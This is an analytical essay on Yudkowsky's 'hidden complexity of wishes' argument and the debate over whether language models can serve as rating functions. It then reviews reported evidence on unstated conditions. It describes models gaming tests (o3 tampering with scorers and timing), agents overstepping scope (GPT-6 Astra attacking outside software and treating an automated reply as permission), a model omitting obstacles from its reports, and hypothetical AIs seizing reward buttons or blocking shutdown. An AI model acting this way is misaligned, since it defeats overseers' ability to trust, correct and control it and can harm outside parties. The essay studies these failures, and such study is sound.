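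The remark that the example isn't about AI is harder to accept as it stands. The 2007 essay sorts genies by power and intelligence and warns that a more intelligent genie would think of things no human would, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon. It also draws comparisons with an arithmetic program and a chess program. It says a safe genie "simply runs the genie's should function", which is how a programmer talks about software. In the comments, Yudkowsky observed that people could use Outcome Pumps to wish for stronger Outcome Pumps, which closely resembles the self-improving AI he was writing about elsewhere. One reader assumed that the lessons about genies were meant for artificial intelligences.

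The device is not an AI, but Yudkowsky was using it to make a point about AI, as he partly concedes in his note when he mentions the larger argument. That doesn't show that he expected machines to misunderstand people, since the parable could be about an AI's goals rather than its understanding.

The Outcome Pump has no model of intent, which limits what the story can prove. The example shows that a powerful optimizer without such a model can be dangerous, but Yudkowsky needs other arguments to show that one that has it would be dangerous too. One LessWrong member never liked the essay because it announces three types of genies and then gives an example of one, without arguing for the classification.

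### Is complexity separate from prediction?

One critic of the note argued that it makes no sense for Yudkowsky to say the essay is about complexity and not about prediction, because Kolmogorov complexity is closely analogous to how hard something is to learn to predict.

This argument has some merit. In the standard theory of learning from short programs, a learner's total error before it predicts well grows roughly with the length of the program that generates the data. If values are complex, they should take longer to learn. But the theory also implies that a learner with enough data will eventually predict well, and developers train language models on trillions of words. The critic suggested a reading of the essay that fits this, in which common-sense moral limits are tricky to learn but AI systems eventually learn them. That claim is reasonable and seems true, but it isn't what Yudkowsky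 says he meant.

The critic also wanted a testable definition of "caring". Under this definition, a system knows how to behave if it behaves properly when given the right incentives, and it cares if it behaves properly in any situation people can practically put it in. Language models care by this standard, because they usually act properly when given simple prompts.

A test like this is much better than an argument about a machine's true goals, but it covers only the situations people have tried. The planner in the table that pursues the typed rating would call the fire crew every time, as long as it had no drug or other way to control the rating, so an observer would reasonably conclude that it cared about the mother.

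The critic's last point may be the most damaging to the burning building as a picture of AI risk. Suppose training produces a system that pursues its own aim and behaves well only while that is the best strategy. In the critic's crude model, this happens once developers train a system to do something complex enough for such scheming to turn up. Training a system to invent molecular nanotechnology might cross that threshold well before training it to respect common-sense morality would. The resulting system would save the user's mother exactly as they wanted if they had power over it, and otherwise wouldn't save her at all, which is unlike a wish that goes wrong through its wording.

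A planner with good foresight has no reason to blow up a building in front of someone who can switch the planner off. The Outcome Pump does so because it has no foresight, so people can at least see the disaster it causes. Anyone worried about a machine that understands intent but doesn't care about it should expect that machine to obey for as long as obeying is useful to it.

### A function that people can use

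Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about forecasting AI, made a more careful argument that readers often mistake for Jiro's. He opens *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) by warning that he is *not* saying MIRI expected AIs to misunderstand human values. He also agrees that MIRI always saw getting an AI to care about those values as a further difficulty.

He discusses a problem that MIRI called value identification, which lies between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. To solve it, people would need a function, in a form they can use, that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. An AI that merely understands values doesn't give them this, because it might lie or refuse to answer when they ask. If they had the function, they could in principle connect it to a general-purpose maximizer and get a benevolent machine.

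Barnett argues that MIRI expected such a function to be hard to produce, mainly because human values are complex. He says GPT-4 was already well on the way to providing one. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the reply. Barnett claimed only that its judgements were approaching those of an ordinary person. He thought a person's judgement was good enough, since Yudkowsky's essay refers to "all the judgments you would make", not to an ideal that people can barely understand.

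If the function exists, the AI can pursue "whatever this function rates highly" instead of a goal that takes thousands or millions of bits to describe. That description is short for anyone who already has the function. This is like inventing a language with a single symbol for a whole morality, except that somebody has built the interpreter.

### How good is the historical case?

Some of Barnett's evidence that MIRI worried about specification is direct. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. In a talk the following year, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.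 He also described both halves of the problem, saying that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good way to learn values and in making sure the system was correctly connected to the resulting objective.

Arbital's description of value identification supports Barnett's argument just as well. It describes a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. According to the page, having such a function would probably solve the whole problem, because superintelligences should be good at gathering facts. As of 2017, the page adds, every formal proposal for a function that would learn this value from evidence had immediately been rejected.

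Barnett's reading of Bensinger is also convincing. In Bensinger's essay, the genie that "knows, but doesn't care" does care about the utility function its programmers wrote, and maximizes it exactly, but it doesn't care what they meant. Misspecification is therefore central to the story, although people often take the phrase to describe a machine that ignores its instructions. One reader of the exchange said that if so, the title was misleading, and that the argument doesn't apply to language models because it assumes a hand-coded utility function. On this view, Bensinger was justified in saying that the genie *might not* care. That seems right, but nobody wrote down a language model's goals, so nobody can look them up to confirm that it does care, either.

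There is less evidence against Barnett, though some of it is in his own footnotes. A MIRI research agenda he quotes calls it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions, but compares this to recognising cats in pictures, which nobody can program directly but a system can learn from examples. MIRI was recommending that machines learn values, so it can't have thought the function had to be written by hand. The agenda also says it is not sufficient for a system to be clever enough to work out the intended goals. Its analogy is that people found out what natural selection "intended" sex for but did not decide that contraceptives were abhorrent.

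MIRI seems to have been most clearly wrong about timing. Barnett guesses that its researchers expected machines to understand natural language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for anyone to use that understanding. In 2010, someone suggested that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and proposed to remember the line. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be this good at language so early. This undermines his argument about the seed AI, because if a system that understands people exists years before a superintelligence, programmers can consult it about what to build.

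It is less clear how much they can rely on it. Under Barnett's later comments, one participant said they wouldn't want to use any current language model as the function, because models make things up and people can talk them out of their principles. The participant thought it was too early to call even this part of the problem solved.

Another gap is that Arbital's function takes a physical description of everything, while a language model rates only what somebody tells it about. "She is outside and the fire is out" sounds excellent but leaves open whether she is breathing. Whoever writes the description has to decide what to mention, which was the user's original difficulty. Barnett notes that GPT-4's judgements came in text, and expected later models that also handle other kinds of input to narrow the gap. A model that could examine the scene and ask questions would narrow it a good deal.

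### Pointing at the function

After the note appeared, Barnett restated his argument under Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky replied that a perfect black box for rating outcomes might simplify some approaches, but they would still be too hard because nobody knows how to get an AI to point at anything. He added that the essay was only about the complexity of what has to get inside the AI, which such a box would not change.

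He also objected to connecting a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI can experiment and discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, also gets it pressed. From the AI's perspective, the button means whatever gets it pressed. The third row of the table describes this case. A commenter under Bensinger's essay had made a similar point in 2013, adding that a reward button would work pretty well until the AI could outwit the person holding it, and that until then the AI would have a reason to say the button had taught it to be good.

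Replacing the person with a circuit that computes the function doesn't obviously help. A commenter in the same thread noted that the AI can tamper with the circuit just as it could with the person. It might set the output to its maximum, or even overwrite the parts of itself that read the output, until it stopped working. Another commenter was less hopeful that it would disable itself, because an AI that wants the output to stay high has to stop people from switching it off.

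Barnett answered that supervisors can stay in control. He argued that evaluating a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use tools with no goals of their own to check and monitor an AI. He also guessed that Yudkowsky's predictions about this would have done worse than those of Paul Christiano, a researcher known for proposals in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Yudkowsky complained that these proposals came years after his essay and had no bearing on whether it was correct. He was right, and Barnett replied that he wasn't disputing the parable itself. But Barnett had been answering Yudkowsky's own question about which clever method he had in mind.

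Another participant, describing their understanding of MIRI's view, objected that people's answers to questions about values are not the values. They imagined a toy system that answers moral questions correctly but contains only low-level physics. Its answers are useful, but finding "human values" inside it would be no easier than finding them in the physics of the real world. Engineers can aim a machine at human values only if it contains a concept that matches the human one and that the rest of the machine can use as its target. On this view, an AI that instead optimized hard for approving answers would kill everyone.

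The participant then applied the same reasoning to "corrigibility", a willingness to accept correction, and to "don't kill all the humans". The core difficulty hardly changed. A simpler target may help, mainly because a machine is more likely to have formed the concept already. If this is right, the difficulty doesn't come from the length of a complete morality.

### Alice's cells

The longest reply to Barnett is a dialogue about growing meat. Alice wants a cow stem cell that she can culture in vats. Sequencing a genome costs a billion dollars in her world, so she can only grow a large batch of cells and see whether the tissue is any good. When she selects for more meat-like tissue, she also selects for other traits, such as cancer-like growths. She estimates that a usable cell needs about 500 particular gene variants, which won't all turn up by accident.

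Bob has found a paper with a formula that rates any genome for this purpose. He says the target is no longer complex, because Alice can refer to the formula. She agrees that a random computer program could now easily print the right genome if the formula were stored on the computer. But she is growing cells, not sampling random programs, and the formula doesn't put the variants into the cells.

The analogy is good because it shows how much Bob's formula would help Alice if she had better equipment. If she could read genomes cheaply, she could rate a million cells and keep the best, which is about 20 bits of selection each time. Without that equipment, she can't apply the formula to the genome, which is what she wants to change. AI developers can easily apply a rating function to a model's behaviour millions of times, and training will then change the behaviour. But behaviour corresponds to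 Alice's tissue, and the model's preferences correspond to the genome. Adding more ratings is therefore like giving Alice more batches of tissue when she still has no way to read the genomes.

Someone objected that the analogy holds only if people have no idea how to use what a system knows to direct what it does. They said people had no idea when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, but there are now several plausible plans for pointing an AI at its own understanding of human values, or at a subsystem's understanding of them. Elsewhere in the discussion, a participant suggested that a lot depends on whether this understanding is available while the AI is still weak enough to control.

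The dialogue's author thought this was off topic, because Barnett had not claimed that people have good ways to install values, only that a short pointer makes their complexity irrelevant. That describes Barnett's argument accurately, but whether machines will be safe depends on whether people have good ways to install values in them.

### Does complexity do any work?

The same author distinguished two arguments that start from complex values. In the first, people can't steer an AI's goals towards anything specific. In the second, they can, but steering gets harder as the target gets more complex. Barnett's function is a reply only to the second argument, because a short pointer doesn't help if nobody can steer at all.

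The earlier comparison of bit counts showed that the argument from no steering works almost as well for simple values. The participant who pointed this out added that, in practice, people can easily get machines to compute very complex functions, including ratings of human values that would have looked like magic in 2007. The main difficulty, if there is one, is getting such a function to serve as the AI's values. The dialogue's author agreed and said they knew of nobody in the discussion who disagreed.

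Given this agreement, complexity matters only when people have partial control over an AI's goals. In one suggested example, researchers can make an AI more or less ambitious but can't influence much else about its goals. A friendly AI would probably be ambitious, so making an AI more ambitious might make it about 1.4 times as likely to be friendly, a gain of half a bit. That gain would matter for a very simple target but would be useless for a complex one.

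Yudkowsky's point about complexity can therefore be true without adding much to the case that AI is dangerous. Most of that case rests on the claim that nobody can reliably choose what an advanced AI pursues, which would be alarming even if human values were simple.

In January 2025, a LessWrong user asked in a post's title whether the "hidden complexity of wishes problem" was solved. People were still linking to the original essay in 2026, including in arguments about the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. The answer depends partly on what the problem was, and several of these disputes are only about that. They are about how to read old texts: whether the Outcome Pump stands for an AI, what Bensinger's genie fails to care about, and how hard MIRI once thought it would be to write down a rating function. Barnett himself says that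 it doesn't really matter whether MIRI's arguments were mistaken ten years ago, and that its present arguments matter far more.

Rereading the essay cannot settle the disagreements about the world. Yudkowsky and Barnett make different predictions about whether supervisors can keep control of the ratings once a system is clever enough to interfere with them. Nobody in the exchange showed whether training on good ratings produces a machine whose goals match what the ratings measure. It is also uncertain whether a model's moral judgements, which are fairly reliable on ordinary cases, would stay reliable in a search for the outcome the model rates highest.

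## How language models handle what a request leaves unsaid

Unlike the Outcome Pump, a language model receives the user's sentence. It may fail to notice a condition the user left out, or it may recognise the condition when asked about it but still break it partway through a long task. Researchers have mostly tested these failures separately, and a model that avoids one can still be prone to the other.

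### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kevin wanted to wash his car and asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

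*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek. According to one, the only reason to drive would be trouble with walking. That answer accounts for a difficulty the person might have, but not for the need to get the car to the car wash.

The question tests little besides whether a model notices what the request leaves unsaid. A model has no score to maximise here and gains nothing by recommending a walk. These models overlooked something that every driver takes for granted, unlike McCarthy's puzzle-solver, who worried about leaks and sea monsters that the puzzle never mentioned.

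Li and colleagues looked more closely at seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This let them read off the probability of each answer directly. For each model they calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is above zero when the model favours walking. They did this at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and repeated it for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that had grasped the errand would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. In all seven models, though, the car wash curve had roughly the same shape as the coffee curve, shifted towards driving by a fairly constant amount. Six of the models went on favouring a walk until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

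The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but it apparently handled the errand the same way as the others. It barely favoured walking even to get coffee 10 metres away, with a score of only 0.9. The car wash shifted that score by about −2.5, to roughly −1.6, or odds of 5 to 1 in favour of driving. Anyone who had asked only the original question would have concluded that this model understood the problem and the others didn't.

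A follow-up to the first car wash paper found that noticing the condition and acting on it can separate even within a single answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short prompt called STAR, after a method that job applicants use for describing a situation, a task, an action and a result. With this prompt alone, the model recommended driving in 100 trials out of 100. When the experimenters put the same prompt inside a longer one of the kind that a commercial product uses, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version and in 6 of 20 with another. With that second version, 7 of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. (The experimenters scored the answers by matching phrases, so they may have misread a few.)

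The car wash results count against Loosemore's view that an AI confused about something basic would be confused about everything. Companies were already using these models to write software when they couldn't reliably identify where a car had to be to be washed.

### Couches and lamps

A model can also get such questions right by always being cautious. If it always says "drive", it will pass any test in which every errand needs a car. So Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios, with the two scenarios in each pair differing by a few words at most. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp changes the best choice, because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is easy to take along. A pair went into the test only if human raters agreed on the right choice for both versions.

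For each model, they subtracted the rate at which it chose the cautious action when the condition didn't apply from the rate when it did. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0. These are five of the eleven results:

| | Cautious choice when the condition applies | Cautious choice when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
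| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

All ten models applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. The human score is somewhat inflated because the pairs were selected based on agreement among the same raters. Most of the models have successors, which may do better.

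The exception was the kind of condition in the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. On those scenarios GPT-5.4 made the right choice in only 47% of samples. When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, models told them to drive 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave a larger set of 500 prompts to 14 models. When a hidden condition applied, the models answered correctly 84% of the time overall, but only 62% when something had to be present.

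Reminding the models to be careful did little good. Li and colleagues told four of them to list the necessary conditions before answering. GPT-5.4 missed about as many conditions as before and invented conditions 5 percentage points more often. With another prompt, in which the models had to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing, DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions 31 points more often.

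Another of their experiments is relevant to Barnett's idea of using a model's judgement as a rating function. They asked GPT-5.4 to grade answers to the scenarios and told it which condition each pair was about. When the condition no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings. One extra sentence about what to look for can therefore make an otherwise very accurate rating function badly wrong.

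### Requests to agents

An *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, so it can do real damage if it misses an unstated condition. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 requests like those people might make to a phone. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but obviously wants to keep active projects and files that have no backup. In another, a user asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and the thread contains internal remarks about pricing.

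The agent could discover these conditions by looking around, for example by checking whether a backup exists before deleting anything, much as the household robot could notice an intact vase. A second language model simulated the phone, and a third checked the agent's actions against a list of criteria, usually three to five. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the criteria in 48.3% of the scenarios.

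That figure is good evidence that such failures are easy to find, but it doesn't show how often people run into them in ordinary use. The test's designers revised scenarios until a model failed them, and discarded any that all of their leading models could pass. The scoring is also strict, since a model that met each of four criteria 83% of the time, independently, would meet all four in slightly under half of the scenarios.

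*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of vague instructions. It presents 69 kinds of task in managing computer systems, based on real incidents. The experimenters kept the system and the one safe action fixed while varying how clearly the instruction stated its purpose, how clearly it identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five setups of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex.

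When an agent acted on the wrong thing, it was usually because the instruction was unclear about which thing to act on. People make the same mistake. It is more worrying that signs of how much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect on the agents' behavior. Whether to guess a missing detail or ask about it should depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A careful technician who isn't sure which of two databases the boss meant will guess if the worst result is a wasted minute, but will ask if the worst result is losing the customer records.

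### "No", ten times out of ten

The car wash models presumably would have kept to the condition if they had noticed it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without supervision, described a different kind of failure in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It reported that leading models sometimes got very high scores on its tests by tampering with the scoring or finding the stored answers, even though they could say that nobody wanted this.

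METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3 wrote code that found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to take almost no time. This closely resembles the explosion in the thought experiment, because the program got an excellent score but was useless.

METR then asked o3 whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no all 10 times. The question may have prompted that answer, because people rarely ask it about a plan they are happy with. But on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its tampering was what the user wanted, so the question alone doesn't produce a "no". o3 judged the user's intention well on many tasks but poorly on others.

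METR contrasts o3 with an older AI that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and collected points by circling instead of finishing the race. That AI had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have recognized that it was cheating. It resembled the Outcome Pump in this respect, while o3 was closer to Bensinger's genie, which knows what people meant.

METR ran an experiment that came close to testing the wish that a genie interpret requests as the wisher does. It added different instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reproduces some of the results. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs. When METR told it to use only methods that "the task's designer likely intended", it planned to cheat in 19. The difference could easily be chance, but the instruction didn't solve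 the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 runs.

Once METR had added that instruction, the constraint against cheating was stated, if only in general terms. The model, o3, still cheated in nearly every run. A longer list of conditions would not have helped much, because o3 was already breaking one it had been given.

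The rate of cheating varied widely between tasks. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of METR's tasks and in about 30% of runs on another. On one task in the second collection, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second collection because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the loophole easier to find and perhaps suggested the idea. Those tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

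People taking the same tests almost never behaved like this, although METR paid them more for better scores. METR knows of only one case, but adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did that.

The MIRI review also describes a preference that nobody intended. OpenAI had trained a reward model, a program that scores other models' answers, and it happened to favor answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used some of their output to train newer models, and several models became fixated on them. Nobody had thought to rule out goblins in the scoring, just as the user in the story hadn't thought to specify "alive". Users could at least see the goblins, whereas a preference that rarely showed up in the models' answers would have been much harder to find.

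### A boundary that nobody spelled out

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left a condition unstated in a test, and real systems were affected. AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an agent practises breaking in to find a piece of data. AISI reports testing seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

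The instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several off-limits systems. OpenAI says that AISI meant the agents to attack only systems inside the range but didn't tell them how they were allowed to use the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the range. Willison, who writes about software, notes that most of the incidents AISI reported involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

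Any human security tester knows not to attack strangers without being told, just as any firefighter knows not to blow up the building. AISI named the lack of an explicit instruction against this as a possible contributing cause, which seems fair, though the agents did know which networks they were supposed to attack.

Willison thought the result entirely unsurprising, because AISI had disabled the filters and put no barrier between the agents and the internet. That explains how the agents could reach outside systems, but not why they tried to use them. An agent that keeps to its task only when a barrier stops it from doing otherwise has not understood the task in the way its users would hope.

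The same month, AISI said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model took an action that was out of scope or that the instructions explicitly prohibited. Grouping these makes sense for AISI's purposes, since either could harm someone, but they may have different causes. An agent that does something nobody thought to forbid may only have misjudged what people wanted. That explanation is less likely when an agent breaks a written rule, because it has usually had the chance to read the rule.

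### When the instructions were clear

AISI then built a test drawing on these earlier incidents and ran it in simulation on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on outside software that nobody had asked it to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

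AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the system were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. The user in the burning-building story never asked for their mother to stay alive, but AISI stated its boundary explicitly, so these runs are not examples of the hidden complexity of wishes.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which suggests it had noticed that the action needed approval. An automated message replied that it should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as consent, in some cases after noting in its reasoning that it was probably automated. The "Accept Outcome" button had the same weakness, since a falling brick could press it. The older models never asked, but they attacked less often. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified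 its actions by saying that the attack wasn't dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it.

According to Punto Informatico, the test behind the 29.2% figure gave Astra a summary of earlier attempts that had failed, so the figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in normal use. The test began in roughly the same position as the invented fire with no crew in reach, with the ordinary way of succeeding already unavailable. If a model took a forbidden route in 30% of the cases where the permitted routes had failed, and they failed in one task in 100, its users would see the forbidden route in only 0.3% of tasks. Astra may also have recognised the simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. AISI concluded only that such behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

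The difference between the models may partly reflect skill rather than willingness, since a weaker model could attempt the attack just as often but complete it less often. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a wider range of unsanctioned activity, and at a higher rate, than the other two.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be accurate if the tests put the models in different situations. A model can learn to respect boundaries in one kind of exercise and still cross them in another. OpenAI seems to accept this. A note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication warns that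 observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November 2026.

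The newer model may not have fully solved the second problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes good results on tests of scope harder to interpret, because a model that can tell a test from real work might keep to the rules only during the test.

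### Writing the unsaid down

Developers now publish guidance on how their models should handle what people leave unsaid. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution says being helpful includes "interpreting instructions neither too literally nor too liberally", and asks Claude to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards.

In the burning-building story, someone who read the request too literally might carry out the mother's body and consider the request fulfilled, while someone who read it too liberally might decide that she shouldn't live alone at her age and take her to a nursing home. The scenarios about couches and lamps suggest that models make both kinds of error, and that discouraging one tends to produce more of the other. The constitution gives no formula for how literally to read a request and relies on the model's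 judgement.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as the literal wording. It also says that an agent and its user should agree on a scope, which covers the smaller goals the agent may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. The agent should stay within that scope unless the user agrees to extend it.

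These documents take nearly the opposite approach to the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to foresee each loophole. They state a few general principles and leave the model to work out what follows, much as Grice thought listeners work out what a speaker leaves unsaid. This is practical only because the models have already learned so much about people.

The constitution also gives guidance for long tasks that run into an obstacle, such as a failed test or a refused permission. Under this guidance, Claude should avoid motivated reasoning in favour of cheating, and be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a boundary doesn't apply. It can simply report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. If OpenAI's model had followed similar guidance in AISI's test, it would have stopped when the permitted routes failed.

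Whether such guidance works depends on how engineers use it in training. If they use it to decide which answers to reward, or train the model on examples of it being followed, it can affect what the model tends to do. Without that training, a sentence in a document has no more effect than METR's added instruction, which o3 disregarded. The rest of the training may still outweigh the guidance, because much of it rewards a model for completing difficult tasks. METR suspects that its tests resemble those tasks more than they resemble the conversations in which models learn to respect people's wishes.

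### Two readings

Optimists can point out that these systems do what people mean most of the time. If someone types "get my mother out of the building" into a current chatbot, it will tell them to call the fire brigade. o3 cheated in fewer than one in 100 runs on METR's larger collection of tasks, and when it did, it usually described what it was doing and wrote programs that failed in obvious ways. METR considers the cheating it saw relatively benign. AISI got its worst results by turning off filters that OpenAI leaves on for the public. Better models and clearer questions should reduce mistakes like the car wash answer.

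The pessimistic reading focuses on when models fail. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained Astra's behaviour by saying that the agent persistently pursued its assigned goal and explored routes its operators hadn't foreseen. Nearly the same description would fit the gas main explosion in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. On this reading, low failure rates on ordinary tasks aren't reassuring, because the Outcome Pump is also fairly safe when a fire crew is about to arrive. Proponents of this reading would instead judge a system by what it does when the goal is hard to reach and it keeps trying.

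The evidence supports the pessimists' account of when failures happen better than it supports Yudkowsky's account of why they happen. Cheating was common when METR's tasks were hard and the loophole was visible, and Astra's attacks came in a test that began with failure. But the conditions that the models broke, "don't tamper with the scorer" and "don't attack anyone outside the test", take only a line each, and the models could often state them unprompted. None of these failures happened because human values contain too much information to write down. They are much better evidence for the separate claim that a system can know what people want and still pursue something else.

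Even that claim needs a qualification, because o3 and Astra didn't act like planners with one fixed goal. The same model would cheat on one run and not on the next, or ask for permission and then accept a reply it had reason to doubt. This looks more like a mixture of habits, some from training for high scores and some from training to respect the user, with the situation affecting which one the model follows. Such a system might be easier to correct than Bensinger's genie, because it already has the right habit and needs to follow it more consistently. But its good behavior is also harder to guarantee, because nobody can check every situation in which it might follow the other habit.
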